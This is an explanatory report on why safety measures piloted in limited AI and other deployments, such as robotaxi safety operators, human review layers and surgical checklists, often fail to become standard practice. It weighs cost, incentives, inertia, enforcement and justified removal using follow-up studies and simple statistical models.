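# Why AI safety measures piloted in limited deployments rarely become standard practice

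## Pilot safety measures and what it means for one to become standard

In March 2026, Uber and the self-driving car developer Motional opened a robotaxi service in Las Vegas. Motional (2026) announced that the cars would at first carry an operator behind the wheel. On 2 December, the companies began offering rides with nobody in the driver's seat, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026).

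The operator was a safety measure, meaning anything people add to an automated system to prevent harm or catch it early, such as a person who can intervene, a test before release, a warning on a screen or an outside audit. Companies and governments often try such measures while a system is still small, and they may or may not extend them as the system grows. The claim that pilot measures rarely become standard practice is about that later stage. It is harder to check than it looks, because whether the empty driver's seat in Las Vegas supports it depends on what Motional intended the operator for and on what "standard" means.

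### Pilots, rollouts, reviewers and records

A pilot is a trial of a measure in a limited deployment (few users, vehicles, cities or months) before anyone decides whether to use it more widely. For example, a social network might show a warning prompt to one user in a hundred for two months, then decide whether to show it to everyone.

People also use "pilot" to mean a trial of the AI system itself, as the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) does in its rules for federal agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list each use of AI as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired, with "pilot" meaning a use that the agency has deployed in a limited test capacity. An earlier OMB memorandum, M-25-21, allows pilots to skip OMB's usual safeguards only if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer certifies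 them, and people can opt in or out where possible. A trial of a system often includes safety measures that are there because the system is new and are not being tested themselves. The Las Vegas operators are an example, since Motional was testing the car and the operators were there as protection. In both kinds of pilot, a safety measure exists at small scale and somebody has to decide what happens to it.

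In a staged rollout, a developer releases a system to more users or places step by step, with a check before each step. Apple offers a simple version to app developers. *Release a version update in phases* sets out Apple's schedule, in which an update reaches 1% of users with automatic updates on the first day, then 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50%, and all of them on the seventh day. The developer can pause the release for up to 30 days in total. The percentages rise on schedule unless someone intervenes, so the check depends on the developer paying attention. Unlike a rollout of this kind, a pilot leads to wider use only if someone decides to go ahead.

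A human review layer consists of people who watch, approve or correct a system's decisions while it operates. A benefits office has one if a caseworker must approve every refusal that its software proposes. Another example is the operator in a robotaxi, whom the industry calls a safety driver or safety monitor.

Monitoring means recording and reporting how a deployed system behaves, especially how it fails, as when a hospital logs every false alarm from its diagnostic software. The US standards institute NIST uses a wider definition. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) counts any kind of measurement once a system is in at least partial operation, which includes most pilots. The paper divides monitoring into six kinds, which measure a system's functions, infrastructure, interactions with users, security, compliance with rules and large-scale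 effects on society.

### Three senses of "standard practice" and four fates

A measure can be standard within one organisation, across an industry, or by legal requirement. A developer that uses Apple's phased release for every update has made it standard in-house. But Apple makes phased release optional, so one developer's practice doesn't show what others do.

An industry can agree that a safety measure is needed and still be far from a standard, as is the case with monitoring. NIST held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report agreement that deployed systems need monitoring, but also that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are only starting to form. Many companies may well monitor their systems, but if each does it in its own way, a newcomer has no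 industry practice to adopt.

OMB's memo M-25-21 sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment and assess their impact. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a legal summary, lists continuing monitoring and human oversight among the other duties. An agency that does not comply must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Pilots that meet OMB's conditions are exempt, although agencies must still apply the safeguards where practicable. A safeguard may therefore be introduced only when the pilot ends, rather than being used in the pilot and then dropped.

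The European Union's AI Act makes monitoring after release mandatory, but Mondaq's legal commentary *Monitoring AI Systems in Production* notes that there are no agreed metrics or validated methods for it yet. A measure can therefore be required by law before it is standard practice in the industry, and a company can use a measure by default for years without any rule requiring it. A claim about how often measures become standard is ambiguous unless it specifies which sense of "standard" it means.

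When a system grows, the organisation may keep a safety measure, water it down, replace it or drop it. Dropping is easy to recognise. Watering down means keeping a measure in name while reducing its coverage, strength or staffing, and it can happen without anybody changing the measure. Suppose twenty reviewers read all 2,000 decisions that a pilot system makes in a day, 100 each. If the system grows to 200,000 decisions a day and the same twenty reviewers remain, they can read 1% of the decisions as carefully as before, or try to read all of them at 10,000 each. The organisation can still truthfully report that human review is in place, so the number of reviewers means little unless it is compared with the size of the system.

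Replacement is harder to judge. Rao and colleagues describe practitioners who had more output than people could check and asked how human annotators should work alongside a language model that grades other models' answers. Such a grader might catch as much as the human readers did, or much less. If it catches much less, the organisation has weakened the measure, whatever it calls the change. Only comparing the two on the same material would show whether this has happened.

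### Temporary safeguards

Some safeguards are temporary, meaning that their owner plans from the start to remove them once the system has shown it does not need them. Major (2026), in *Motional Robotaxis Now Available on Uber in Las Vegas*, called the months with operators a "supervised service phase" and said that rider-only service would follow within the year. Major is Motional's chief executive, so this was the company's stated plan on launch day.

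Suppose that ten robotaxi companies start with safety operators and all ten later remove them. A count that treated the operators as a permanent measure would record ten failures, even though every company did what it said it would do. Keeping the operators permanently would have defeated the purpose of a driverless service. A temporary safeguard should be judged by whether the condition for removing it was met before it was removed. A bias audit of a hiring tool, by contrast, needs to be repeated even after a good result, because the tool, its data and its applicants keep changing.

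Temporary safeguards can also last longer than planned. When Motional and Uber first launched in Las Vegas in late 2022, they put operators in the cars and aimed for driverless public service in 2023. That service began about three years after the target, with a new driving system. Such a delay is weak evidence that a company considered the car's performance before removing the operator, since financial and engineering problems also cause delays.

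A company can start calling a measure temporary once it becomes inconvenient, so what the company said when it introduced the measure is a better guide. A stated condition for removal is better still. Motional's two announcements of March 2026 gave a target date and mentioned collecting customer feedback, but they included no crash rate or other threshold that the cars had to meet first. From those announcements alone, an outsider could tell that the removal was planned but not whether the cars' performance justified it.

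### Five explanations

If organisations do drop or weaken measures that were meant to last, they may do so for one or more of several reasons.

The cost explanation is that companies drop safety measures because their total cost grows with the size of the system. An operator in every car costs roughly as much per ride in a fleet of ten as in a fleet of ten thousand, but a company can write off the loss on ten cars as research, and it cannot do that for long with ten thousand. If this explanation is right, measures that need a person for every car or every decision should disappear first, software that costs little more for a million users than for a thousand should last, and cheaper substitutes should appear around the time of expansion. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the expense of thorough monitoring, the added cost of a human in the loop and the difficulty of hiring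 qualified people.

An organisation may also drop a safety measure because it lowers a number the organisation is rewarded for, such as user engagement or speed of release. Cheap measures that work are the best test of this incentive explanation. For example, a warning prompt costs almost nothing to display, so if a social network finds that one reduces both harm and the time people spend on the site, and then removes it, running costs are a poor explanation. If incentives are the reason, managers should also mention the number when they discuss the measure among themselves, and measures that don't affect the number should survive. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues about competitive pressure, a "move fast" mindset and a lack of incentives to report incidents. Like the remarks about cost, these show what practitioners see as obstacles to monitoring, but not that anyone dropped a measure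 because of them.

Under the inertia explanation, a measure lapses without anyone deciding against it, because no one owns it and no existing routine carries it forward. If so, there should be no memo or meeting about dropping it, and its survival should depend more on whether it was built into something already running than on how well it worked. Inertia is easy to confuse with cost, since a measure without a routine usually lacks a budget too. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) separated the two in a setting outside AI, following up trials in which US cities had tested reworded letters and emails to residents. Cities were much more likely to keep a tested wording if it changed a message they already sent than if the trial had created a new message. The cost of paper and postage for new letters might have explained the gap, but the pattern was similar for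 online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, so the study's main interpretation is inertia. Letters about unpaid bills are very different from safety measures, but the same comparison would work for any measure with a running cost near zero.

On the enforcement explanation, measures lapse or become a formality because no rule requires them or nobody enforces the rule. If so, the same company should behave differently under different regulators. Where a rule exists but no one checks compliance, companies should produce plenty of documents that satisfy its wording and do little else. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common. Weak enforcement is never a complete explanation, because it explains why nothing stopped an organisation from dropping a measure but not why the organisation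 wanted to drop it or forgot it.

Finally, the justified-removal explanation is that organisations drop measures that did not work or that the system no longer needs. If so, data from before the removal should suggest this, harm should not rise afterwards, and measures that work should survive more often than those that do not. This explanation deserves full weight but also some suspicion, because an organisation that dropped a measure to save money would also say it was no longer needed. Human operators in robotaxis are a difficult case because they are expensive and were always meant to become unnecessary, so both the cost explanation and the justified-removal explanation predict that they will go. The timing may help distinguish the two. Removal driven by cost should come when the fleet expands or funds run short, while justified removal should come when the cars pass a performance level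 set in advance.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Testing the claim that pilots rarely become standard practice requires counting all the trials, including those that did not lead to adoption. DellaVigna and colleagues had the records of every trial that one advisory unit ran with cities between 2015 and 2019, and asked each city department what it had done since. They note that data sets tracking adoption are rare. Well-known cases cannot replace a full count, because a measure that an organisation quietly kept seldom makes the news.

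A single document can be better evidence of motive than a count. A court exhibit may contain an email in which a manager explains why the company rejected a safety feature, although lawyers choose exhibits to win a case and leave out emails that do not help. Crash investigators reconstruct decisions in more detail than almost anyone else, but only after something has gone wrong. Interviews and case reports can uncover lapses that left no written record, but they depend on people's memories and are affected by their wish to look reasonable.

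Fleet and permit records give dates and numbers of vehicles but usually don't explain them. Compliance checks show whether organisations follow the rules that apply to them, which is direct evidence about enforcement. AI developers' release records let a reader track a safeguard from model to model, as far as the developer chose to publish that information. In an A/B test, a company gives a feature to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The test can show whether a safety feature fails to reduce harm, which would be a good reason to drop it, and whether it lowers engagement, which would be a tempting reason. However, the test ends before the company decides whether to keep the feature. Theoretical models describe the conditions under which a measure that succeeds in a pilot would fail at full scale, but finding out how often those conditions hold requires other evidence.

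Inertia is the hardest of the five explanations to document. When a measure lapses without anyone deciding to end it, courts and investigators have little to find, so evidence drawn mostly from lawsuits and crashes will tend to make removal look more deliberate than it was.

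## Follow-up studies of how many tested measures are adopted

Nobody appears to have published a full count of what became of piloted AI safety measures. Organisations sometimes report on their own pilots. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*, for example, covers an Australian government pilot of a risk assessment for uses of AI. But a report on one pilot cannot show how often measures are adopted, and organisations may prefer to write about pilots that went well. The nearest counts come from city government and foreign aid, and surgery offers a well-documented case of a safety measure that spread.

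### Reworded letters in US cities

The follow-up of US city trials by DellaVigna and colleagues is unusually complete. The trials came from the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, an advisory unit that applies behavioural science to public services. In a typical trial, a city sent some people with unpaid traffic fines its usual letter and others a simplified version, then compared how many in each group paid within three months. The researchers excluded trials that were hard to compare, such as those without a clear control group, which left 73 trials in 67 departments of 30 cities. They spent a year contacting the departments, starting in March 2021, and had about four exchanges with each. They found out for all 73 trials whether the city had adopted what it tested, so the result does not depend on which departments chose to answer.

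The study defined adoption generously, counting a trial if the city had used at least one of the tested versions at any time afterwards, even if it had since stopped. If a version combined several changes, using half of them was enough. By this definition, cities adopted versions from 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. At least one new version had done better than the control in 57 trials, and in 33 the improvement was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce one so large.

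Before publishing, the researchers asked 118 people, most of them academics or staff of similar advisory units, to predict the results.

| Trials | Average forecast of adoption | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| All | 32% | 27% (20 of 73) |
| No improvement, or a worse outcome | 11% | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Improvement, not significant | 23% | 25% (6 of 24) |
| Significant improvement | 47% | 30% (10 of 33) |
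| City staff who ran the trial had left | 18% | 19% (5 of 27) |
| At least one of them remained | 44% | 33% (15 of 46) |
| New communication | 30% | 12% (6 of 52) |
| Rewording of an existing communication | 41% | 67% (14 of 21) |

The forecasters were close on the overall adoption rate but wrong about what drives it. They expected cities to follow the evidence much more closely than they did. Adoption rose from 17% for the third of trials with the smallest effects to 38% for the third with the largest, but with so few trials that difference could be chance. Adoption depended far more on whether the city was already sending the message before the trial.

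Cities adopted nine of the ten rewordings of existing messages that had produced a significant improvement, but only one of the 23 new messages that had. If cities had been dropping messages because they did not work, they should have kept most of those 23, so ineffectiveness explains little of the failure to adopt them.

If cities had adopted every version that beat its control, outcomes such as the share of people paying a bill would have improved by an average of 2.70 percentage points, assuming the effects lasted. The versions they adopted account for 0.89 points, a third of that. For existing messages, the improvement from adopted versions was 2.31 of a possible 3.24 points, and for new messages it was 0.32 of 2.48.

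### Why the researchers favour inertia over cost

The main evidence against cost as the explanation is that the gap in adoption between existing and new messages was similar on paper and online. On paper, cities adopted 64% of the tested changes to existing messages and 7% of the new messages. Online, they adopted 83% and 17%, although only six of the online trials involved existing messages.

The gap remained when the researchers compared trials within each of the ten cities that had run both kinds, which suggests that it did not arise only because better-run cities send more letters and adopt more improvements. In the 46 trials where a new message was not adopted, the city sent nothing afterwards. When cities did not adopt a change to an existing message, they kept sending the old wording in five of seven cases. It seems that cities kept sending existing messages, with or without the improvement,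 because they already did so routinely, and that they had no such routine for new ones.

The comparison does not rule out staffing costs. Even when an email is free to send, someone has to draw up the list of recipients and handle the replies. A department that never assigned this work to anyone faces a small staffing cost and also lacks a routine, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two.

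### How far letters resemble AI safeguards

DellaVigna and colleagues think adoption was at least as likely in their setting as in most comparable ones. The changes were cheap, and the departments that would adopt them had helped to design them. The cities had volunteered, and legal and political objections had mostly been resolved before the trial. A safeguard that needs a paid reviewer for every hundred decisions would not be cheap. Many of the letters also brought in money for the city that sent them, whereas an AI safeguard often protects people outside the organisation that pays for it. Both differences suggest AI safeguards would be adopted less often.

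Safeguards built into software may last longer than trial letters. A letter stops when its trial ends, but once a company has built a warning prompt into an app for all its users, the prompt stays until an engineer removes it, so inertia would protect it. The city results suggest that an extra test in an existing release procedure would outlast a new weekly meeting to review incidents, even if the meeting caught more problems, but nobody has checked this for AI systems.

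Technology companies run far more experiments than cities do, and the forecasters expected firms to adopt more of what they test. The researchers knew of no comprehensive record that would show whether firms do. They mention that some companies' testing platforms automatically adopt whichever version performs best, which removes the inertia. For a safety feature, this helps only if the platform measures safety. A platform that ranks versions by time spent on the site would discard a prompt that reduced both harm and use, even if no manager decided to drop it.

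### Innovations funded by US foreign aid

A second count comes from Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), a fund inside the US Agency for International Development (USAID) that paid for trials of new ideas in poor countries. It has since left the government and continues as an independent fund, according to the Center for Global Development. DIV gave less than $100,000 for a pilot, up to $1 million for a larger test and up to $15 million for expansion. The Center for Global Development's *The Case for Evidence-Based Innovation and Implications for USAID (and Beyond)* reports that nine of the 41 innovations DIV backed between 2010 and 2012 went on to reach more than a million people. *Innovation, Experimentation, and Economics* (Kremer, 2023) puts the rate at 17% for the 24 pilot awards and 25% for the 18 larger tests, a difference that could be due to chance. Kremer was DIV's scientific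 director and helped to develop some of the innovations, but the count covers the whole early portfolio, including the failures.

Reaching a million people is different from becoming standard practice in any of its three senses. A million users can be a small part of a large country's population, and a method that every clinic in a small country uses by default could reach fewer than a million people. The result also depends on the choice of threshold. DellaVigna and colleagues, citing a 2019 version of the same research, count 12 of the 41 as adopted at scale, which would be 29% instead of 22%.

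The innovations that spread tended to cost little per person and to use existing distribution networks, such as those of a government or a large business. The use of existing networks resembles the advantage that existing letters had in the cities. The low cost per person supports the cost explanation, although cost had little to do with the results for letters, perhaps because almost all letters are cheap. Both patterns are tentative because they rest on only nine successes.

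Kremer's main argument is that a portfolio with a low success rate can still be a very good investment. The whole portfolio cost about $16 million, and five of the nine widely used innovations had produced net benefits of about $281 million by 2019, at least 17 times as much. One of the five was a safety measure, road safety stickers in Kenyan minibuses, which cut accidents by 25% in a trial and later spread to more than 40,000 vehicles. A fund can do well on a few large successes because it is choosing among unrelated ideas, most of which it expects to fail. That reasoning applies only partly to the safeguards on a single AI system, since each may protect against a different kind of failure, in which case the success of one would not make up for the loss of another.

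### A safety measure that spread without its effect

The surgical safety checklist is much more like an AI safeguard than a letter about a fine is, because it is a human check on a dangerous process. It spread extremely fast. The World Health Organization (WHO) version has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. These include the patient's identity, allergies, antibiotics and a count of sponges and needles.

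*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported a trial of a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients followed before the checklist was introduced to 0.8% among 3,955 followed afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Within weeks of publication, Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide checklist programme. A few years later, almost 6,000 hospitals worldwide were using the checklist or had expressed interest in it.

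In Ontario, the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical safety checklist. By that September, all 101 hospitals in a later study had introduced one. That study, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), compared operations in the three months before each hospital's start date with those in the three months after it, more than 200,000 procedures in all. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

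Some of the contrast comes from differences between the hospitals. Half of the pilot sites were in low- or middle-income countries, where deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four high-income sites, one of them in Toronto, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, so the checklist may have helped there, but a fall of a third, as at the pilot's high-income sites, looks unlikely. Complication rates are harder to compare because the pilot used specially trained data collectors and the Ontario study relied on administrative records.

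One of several explanations Urbach and colleagues offer is that Ontario's staff often did not really carry out the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but these were their own figures. In a Dutch hospital that had made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell after the checklist was introduced only among patients whose checklists were fully completed, though staff may have skipped items more often in the riskiest cases. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (2014) reports that Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, also doubted the near-perfect figures in an editorial published with the Ontario study. If these doubts are justified, hospitals weakened the measure in practice while publicly reporting almost universal use.

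Support for staff differed too. Each pilot hospital had a local leader, management backing, staff training and a visit from the lead investigators, who also told it where its existing practice fell short. Ontario did not require team training, although nearly all its hospitals ran some educational programme. Most other studies that found large benefits had combined the checklist with extensive training or a broader safety system. On this account, the pilot worked because it combined the checklist with support for staff, whereas Ontario adopted the cheapest part, the checklist.

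The pilot may also have overstated the benefit. It had no control group, and people who know researchers are watching may work more carefully. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference to the fall in complications, but staff knew about the study whether or not an observer was present. Urbach and colleagues add that with thousands of hospitals adopting checklists, some will improve by chance, and those are the most likely to publish. If the pilot did overstate the benefit, Ontario lost little by not reproducing it.

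Later evidence has not settled the dispute. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the death rate among surgical patients in Scotland fell by about 37% when checklists were introduced in all acute hospitals as part of a national safety programme. Non-surgical patients did not show the same improvement. The rest of the programme may explain part of the fall, which would fit the view that a checklist works best with other support. Scotland's experience still counts against the idea that a checklist must lose its effect once a whole country uses it.

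### What the numbers imply for "rarely"

In the two counts, between about a sixth and a third of the tested measures spread, depending on the stage and the definition. "Rarely" is too strong a word for one in four. Some measures also did not deserve to spread, so full adoption is the wrong comparison. In the city trials, 45% of the measures produced a significant improvement, so cities that adopted only those would still have rejected more than half of what they tested. It is more worrying that cities adopted only 30% of the measures with a significant benefit.

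"Rarely" does fit the measures that needed a new routine. Cities kept 12% of their new messages, and an even smaller share of those that had clearly worked. The checklist was also a new routine, but it spread to every hospital in the Ontario study when a ministry began publishing figures on its use. This suggests that a new AI safeguard is unlikely to be adopted unless it attaches to something the organisation already does or an outside body asks about it, though that is a guess from other fields. The Ontario results are also a reason not to treat adoption as success, because a survey of checklist use alone would have recorded a nearly perfect outcome.

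## Models of what changes between a pilot and full scale

Ontario's hospitals adopted the surgical checklist but did not reproduce the pilot's results. Economists, statisticians and AI researchers have models that could explain outcomes like this, and why an organisation might drop a measure that worked. The models concern the cost of human review, the rarity of serious harm, the choice of pilot sites and competition between developers. Most need only simple arithmetic, so it is easy to see how much their conclusions depend on the assumptions.

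### The cost of human review

The number of people a human review layer needs depends on four quantities:

reviewers = items × share reviewed × minutes per item ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Suppose a system produces 1 million items a day, such as posts or chatbot answers, and people review 1% of them at 30 seconds each. Reviewing those 10,000 items takes 5,000 minutes. If each reviewer has six productive hours (360 minutes) a day, the system needs about 14 reviewers. If it grows to 1 billion items a day and nothing else changes, it needs about 13,900 reviewers.

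An organisation can avoid hiring that many reviewers by having software choose which items they see, or by reviewing a fixed number of items instead of a fixed share. The table compares these options, assuming that one item in 10,000 is harmful, that reviewers recognise every harmful item they see, and that the software flags 0.1% of all items, including half of the harmful ones.

| Items a day | What people review | Reviewers | Harmful items produced | Harmful items caught |
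|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Random 1% | 14 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 billion | Random 1% | 13,900 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion | The 0.1% that software flags | 1,400 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 billion | Random 10,000 items | 14 | 100,000 | 1 |

With the filter, a tenth of the staff, reviewing only the items it flags, catch fifty times as many harmful items as they would by reviewing a random 1% of all items. Replacing broad human review with software and a smaller team can therefore improve protection, if the software is good. But the reviewers never see what the filter misses, so the organisation also needs to review a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many harmful ones get through.

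The fixed sample in the last row is almost useless for stopping harm, but it estimates the rate of harmful items as well at 1 billion items a day as at 1 million, because its precision depends on how many items people review and hardly at all on how many the system produces. After about three months, 14 reviewers would know that rate to within roughly 20%. A fixed sample therefore weakens the original safety measure if its purpose was to prevent harm, but not if its purpose was to estimate how much harm occurs.

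The main objection to the cost explanation is that growth does not make review more expensive per item. At $30 per productive hour, reviewing 1% of items costs $2,500 a day for 1 million items and $2.5 million for 1 billion, or a quarter of a cent per item in both cases. A company that earns several cents per item can afford this at any size. The formula explains a decision to drop review only if the company subsidised review during the pilot, earns very little per item, or has managers who react to the total bill.

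The cost per item can also rise. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind point out in *What Can We Learn From Experiments?* that a small study can rely on a few bright, keen graduate students who work for a good recommendation letter. A large programme has to hire professionals, and must either pay more for people of the same quality or accept worse ones. A company can probably find 14 careful reviewers, but if it needs 13,900 it may have to settle for less careful work, which the formula would not show. However, some safeguards become cheaper with growth, such as when a robotaxi company replaces the operator in each car with remote staff who each cover many cars.

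### Harms too rare for a pilot to show

If a harm does not occur in the n trials of a pilot, the rule of three estimates that its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided that n is above 30.

The rule comes from a short calculation. If each trial independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the exact limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials. At any higher p, the chance of n trials without harm would be below 5%. For large n the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

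*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* applies this kind of reasoning to a hospital that drops a safeguard. The hospital is short of beds with heart monitors, so it puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, nobody has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3%, which would be alarmingly high for patients considered low-risk.

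California's permit rules set a minimum test distance of 50,000 miles for automated cars. Driving that far without a crash shows only that a car probably crashes no more than once per 16,700 miles. American drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, according to figures in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). The upper limit for the car is therefore about 32 times the human rate. Even a car that crashed ten times as often as a human driver would have a 39% chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash.

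Deaths are much rarer than crashes, at 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculate that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the fleet did have fatal crashes, at a rate like the human one, measuring that rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

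The robotaxi company Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. This is about the distance in RAND's calculation, although that calculation assumes no deaths. By Waymo's own comparison, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarised in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers.

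A pilot can provide useful evidence about common harms even when it is far too small to do so for rare ones. Waymo explains that a comparison reaches statistical significance sooner when the outcome is common and the difference is large. It was able to show a difference in less extreme outcomes with far fewer than 275 million miles. In 71.1 million miles, its cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and human drivers would have been in about 117. Kalra and Paddock likewise calculate that a few million miles without failure would be enough to assess injuries and crashes.

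Waymo accumulated driverless miles only after it removed the operators from its cars. While an operator is in the car, the safety record reflects the car and the operator together, so the developer has to estimate how the car would have done alone. The best evidence that a car is safe without an operator comes from running it without one. Removing operators from a few cars first limits the harm if the estimate was wrong, which is one reason to prefer a staged rollout.

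Rare harms also make it hard to show that a safeguard works. Suppose a chatbot contributes to a serious injury in one of every 100,000 users, and a warning prompt would halve that rate. In a pilot with 10,000 users, the company should expect 0.1 injuries without the prompt and 0.05 with it, so it will most likely see none either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 4.7 million users with the prompt and as many without it. If the company drops the prompt because the pilot showed no benefit, it does so without evidence that the prompt failed.

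Some statisticians object to using the rule of three for decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that cautious upper limits can backfire when used in later calculations, and that analysts should combine the data with what they already know. For a car, that might include simulations, closed-track tests and the record of an earlier model. The rule can also mislead people who compare risks. Suppose an established operation kills 1% of patients, a rate known from thousands of cases, and a new one has killed none of its first 100. The rule gives the new operation an upper limit of 3%, so a surgeon who compared the two numbers would reject it, although the data slightly favour it. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* warns about such comparisons, and adds that combining several of these limits compounds the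 pessimism.

The objection is correct that 3/n is an upper limit and should not be used as a best guess. Prior knowledge can shorten a trial considerably, but for a new kind of system much of that knowledge comes from the developer, who has an interest in expanding. The rule still helps check whether a clean record is enough on its own to justify expanding, and it usually isn't when the pilot is small and the harm is rare.

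### Reviewers who rarely see a failure

The cost formula assumes that the thousandth item gets the same attention as the first. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each item reads 720 a day. If one item in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer sees a random sample, a harmful one turns up about every 14 working days. If the developer improves the system until only one in a million is harmful, the average gap grows to more than five years.

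People who supervise automated systems tend to miss failures when the automation is usually right and other tasks compete for their attention, according to experiments reviewed in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). The problem affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. A well-known example is the inattentive operator in Uber's fatal 2018 self-driving car crash. A human monitor may therefore become less effective as the system improves, even if staffing and instructions stay the same.

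Human review is still useful even if reviewers miss half of the failures, and organisations can design the work to keep them alert. In the earlier example, one in 20 of the items that the software filter sends to reviewers is harmful, so each reviewer sees about 36 harmful items a day. An organisation can also plant known failures among the real items and count how many its reviewers find. If 1% of the items are planted, each reviewer sees about seven of them a day, which takes 1% of their time. The organisation can then tell whether its reviewers are still catching failures, which it can't learn from the number of reviewers alone.

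Green (2022) goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies still make it easier for governments to justify using flawed algorithms. Officials can point to the human overseer, who may take the blame for errors that nobody in that position could have caught. Green proposes instead that agencies first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

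If Green is right, keeping a human review layer as a system grows can be worse than openly dropping it, because it reassures people without protecting them. Whether it is worse depends on how well the reviewers perform and what would happen without them. Weak oversight is probably better than none if an agency would use the algorithm anyway, but it does harm if a legislature allows the algorithm only because oversight was promised.

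### Pilot sites that differ from the rest

Even a large, careful trial can mislead if it takes place where the measure works unusually well. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) studies this problem using an energy-saving programme run by the company Opower, which mailed households a report comparing their electricity use with their neighbours', along with tips for using less. By February 2013, 58 US utilities had tested the programme in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households.

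Across the first ten sites, the reports reduced electricity use by about 1.7%. Allcott used detailed data from more than 500,000 households at those sites to predict the effect at the next 101, adjusting for differences such as house size and electric heating. The actual reduction at the later sites averaged 1.26%, and the predictions were 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points too high, depending on the method. In a national programme, an error of that size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million. The adjustments also did not help predict which later sites would do better or worse.

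Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme early, and their customers responded more strongly. Utilities often started with the households in their areas that used the most electricity and so had more to save. Many for-profit utilities joined only after others had shown that the programme worked, and their customers tended to respond less. An earlier test, with about 300 homes in a wealthy California suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those at the first ten sites.

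The early utilities may still have chosen well. Allcott notes that starting with the most responsive households is sensible when an organisation has limited capacity or doubts that a programme will work. The later sites still saved about three-quarters as much energy as the first ten. A smaller effect at scale is a reason to lower expectations, but not to drop the measure unless the effect no longer justifies the cost.

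AI safeguards could be subject to the same bias. A hospital that volunteers to test a procedure for reporting AI errors probably has staff who already care about errors, so the procedure may work less well elsewhere. The bias can also make a pilot understate a programme's benefit. Allcott points out that innovative organisations may already have other effective programmes, which leaves less for a new one to improve. An extra audit might catch almost nothing at a cautious company with several layers of testing, but a great deal at a careless company that would never have volunteered for the pilot.

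Researchers often call the shrinking of an effect at larger scale a "voltage drop". Al-Ubaydli and colleagues trace it to unrepresentative participants, unrepresentative conditions and mistaken statistical conclusions. Mistaken conclusions can produce a drop even if nothing about the measure changes. Suppose organisations test 100 safeguards, of which ten work. If a trial detects a working safeguard 80% of the time and wrongly approves a useless one 5% of the time, eight working safeguards and four or five useless ones will pass. More than a third of the safeguards that passed their pilots will then fail at full scale. Requiring each safeguard to pass a second, independent trial would raise the share of approved safeguards that work from 64% to about 97%.

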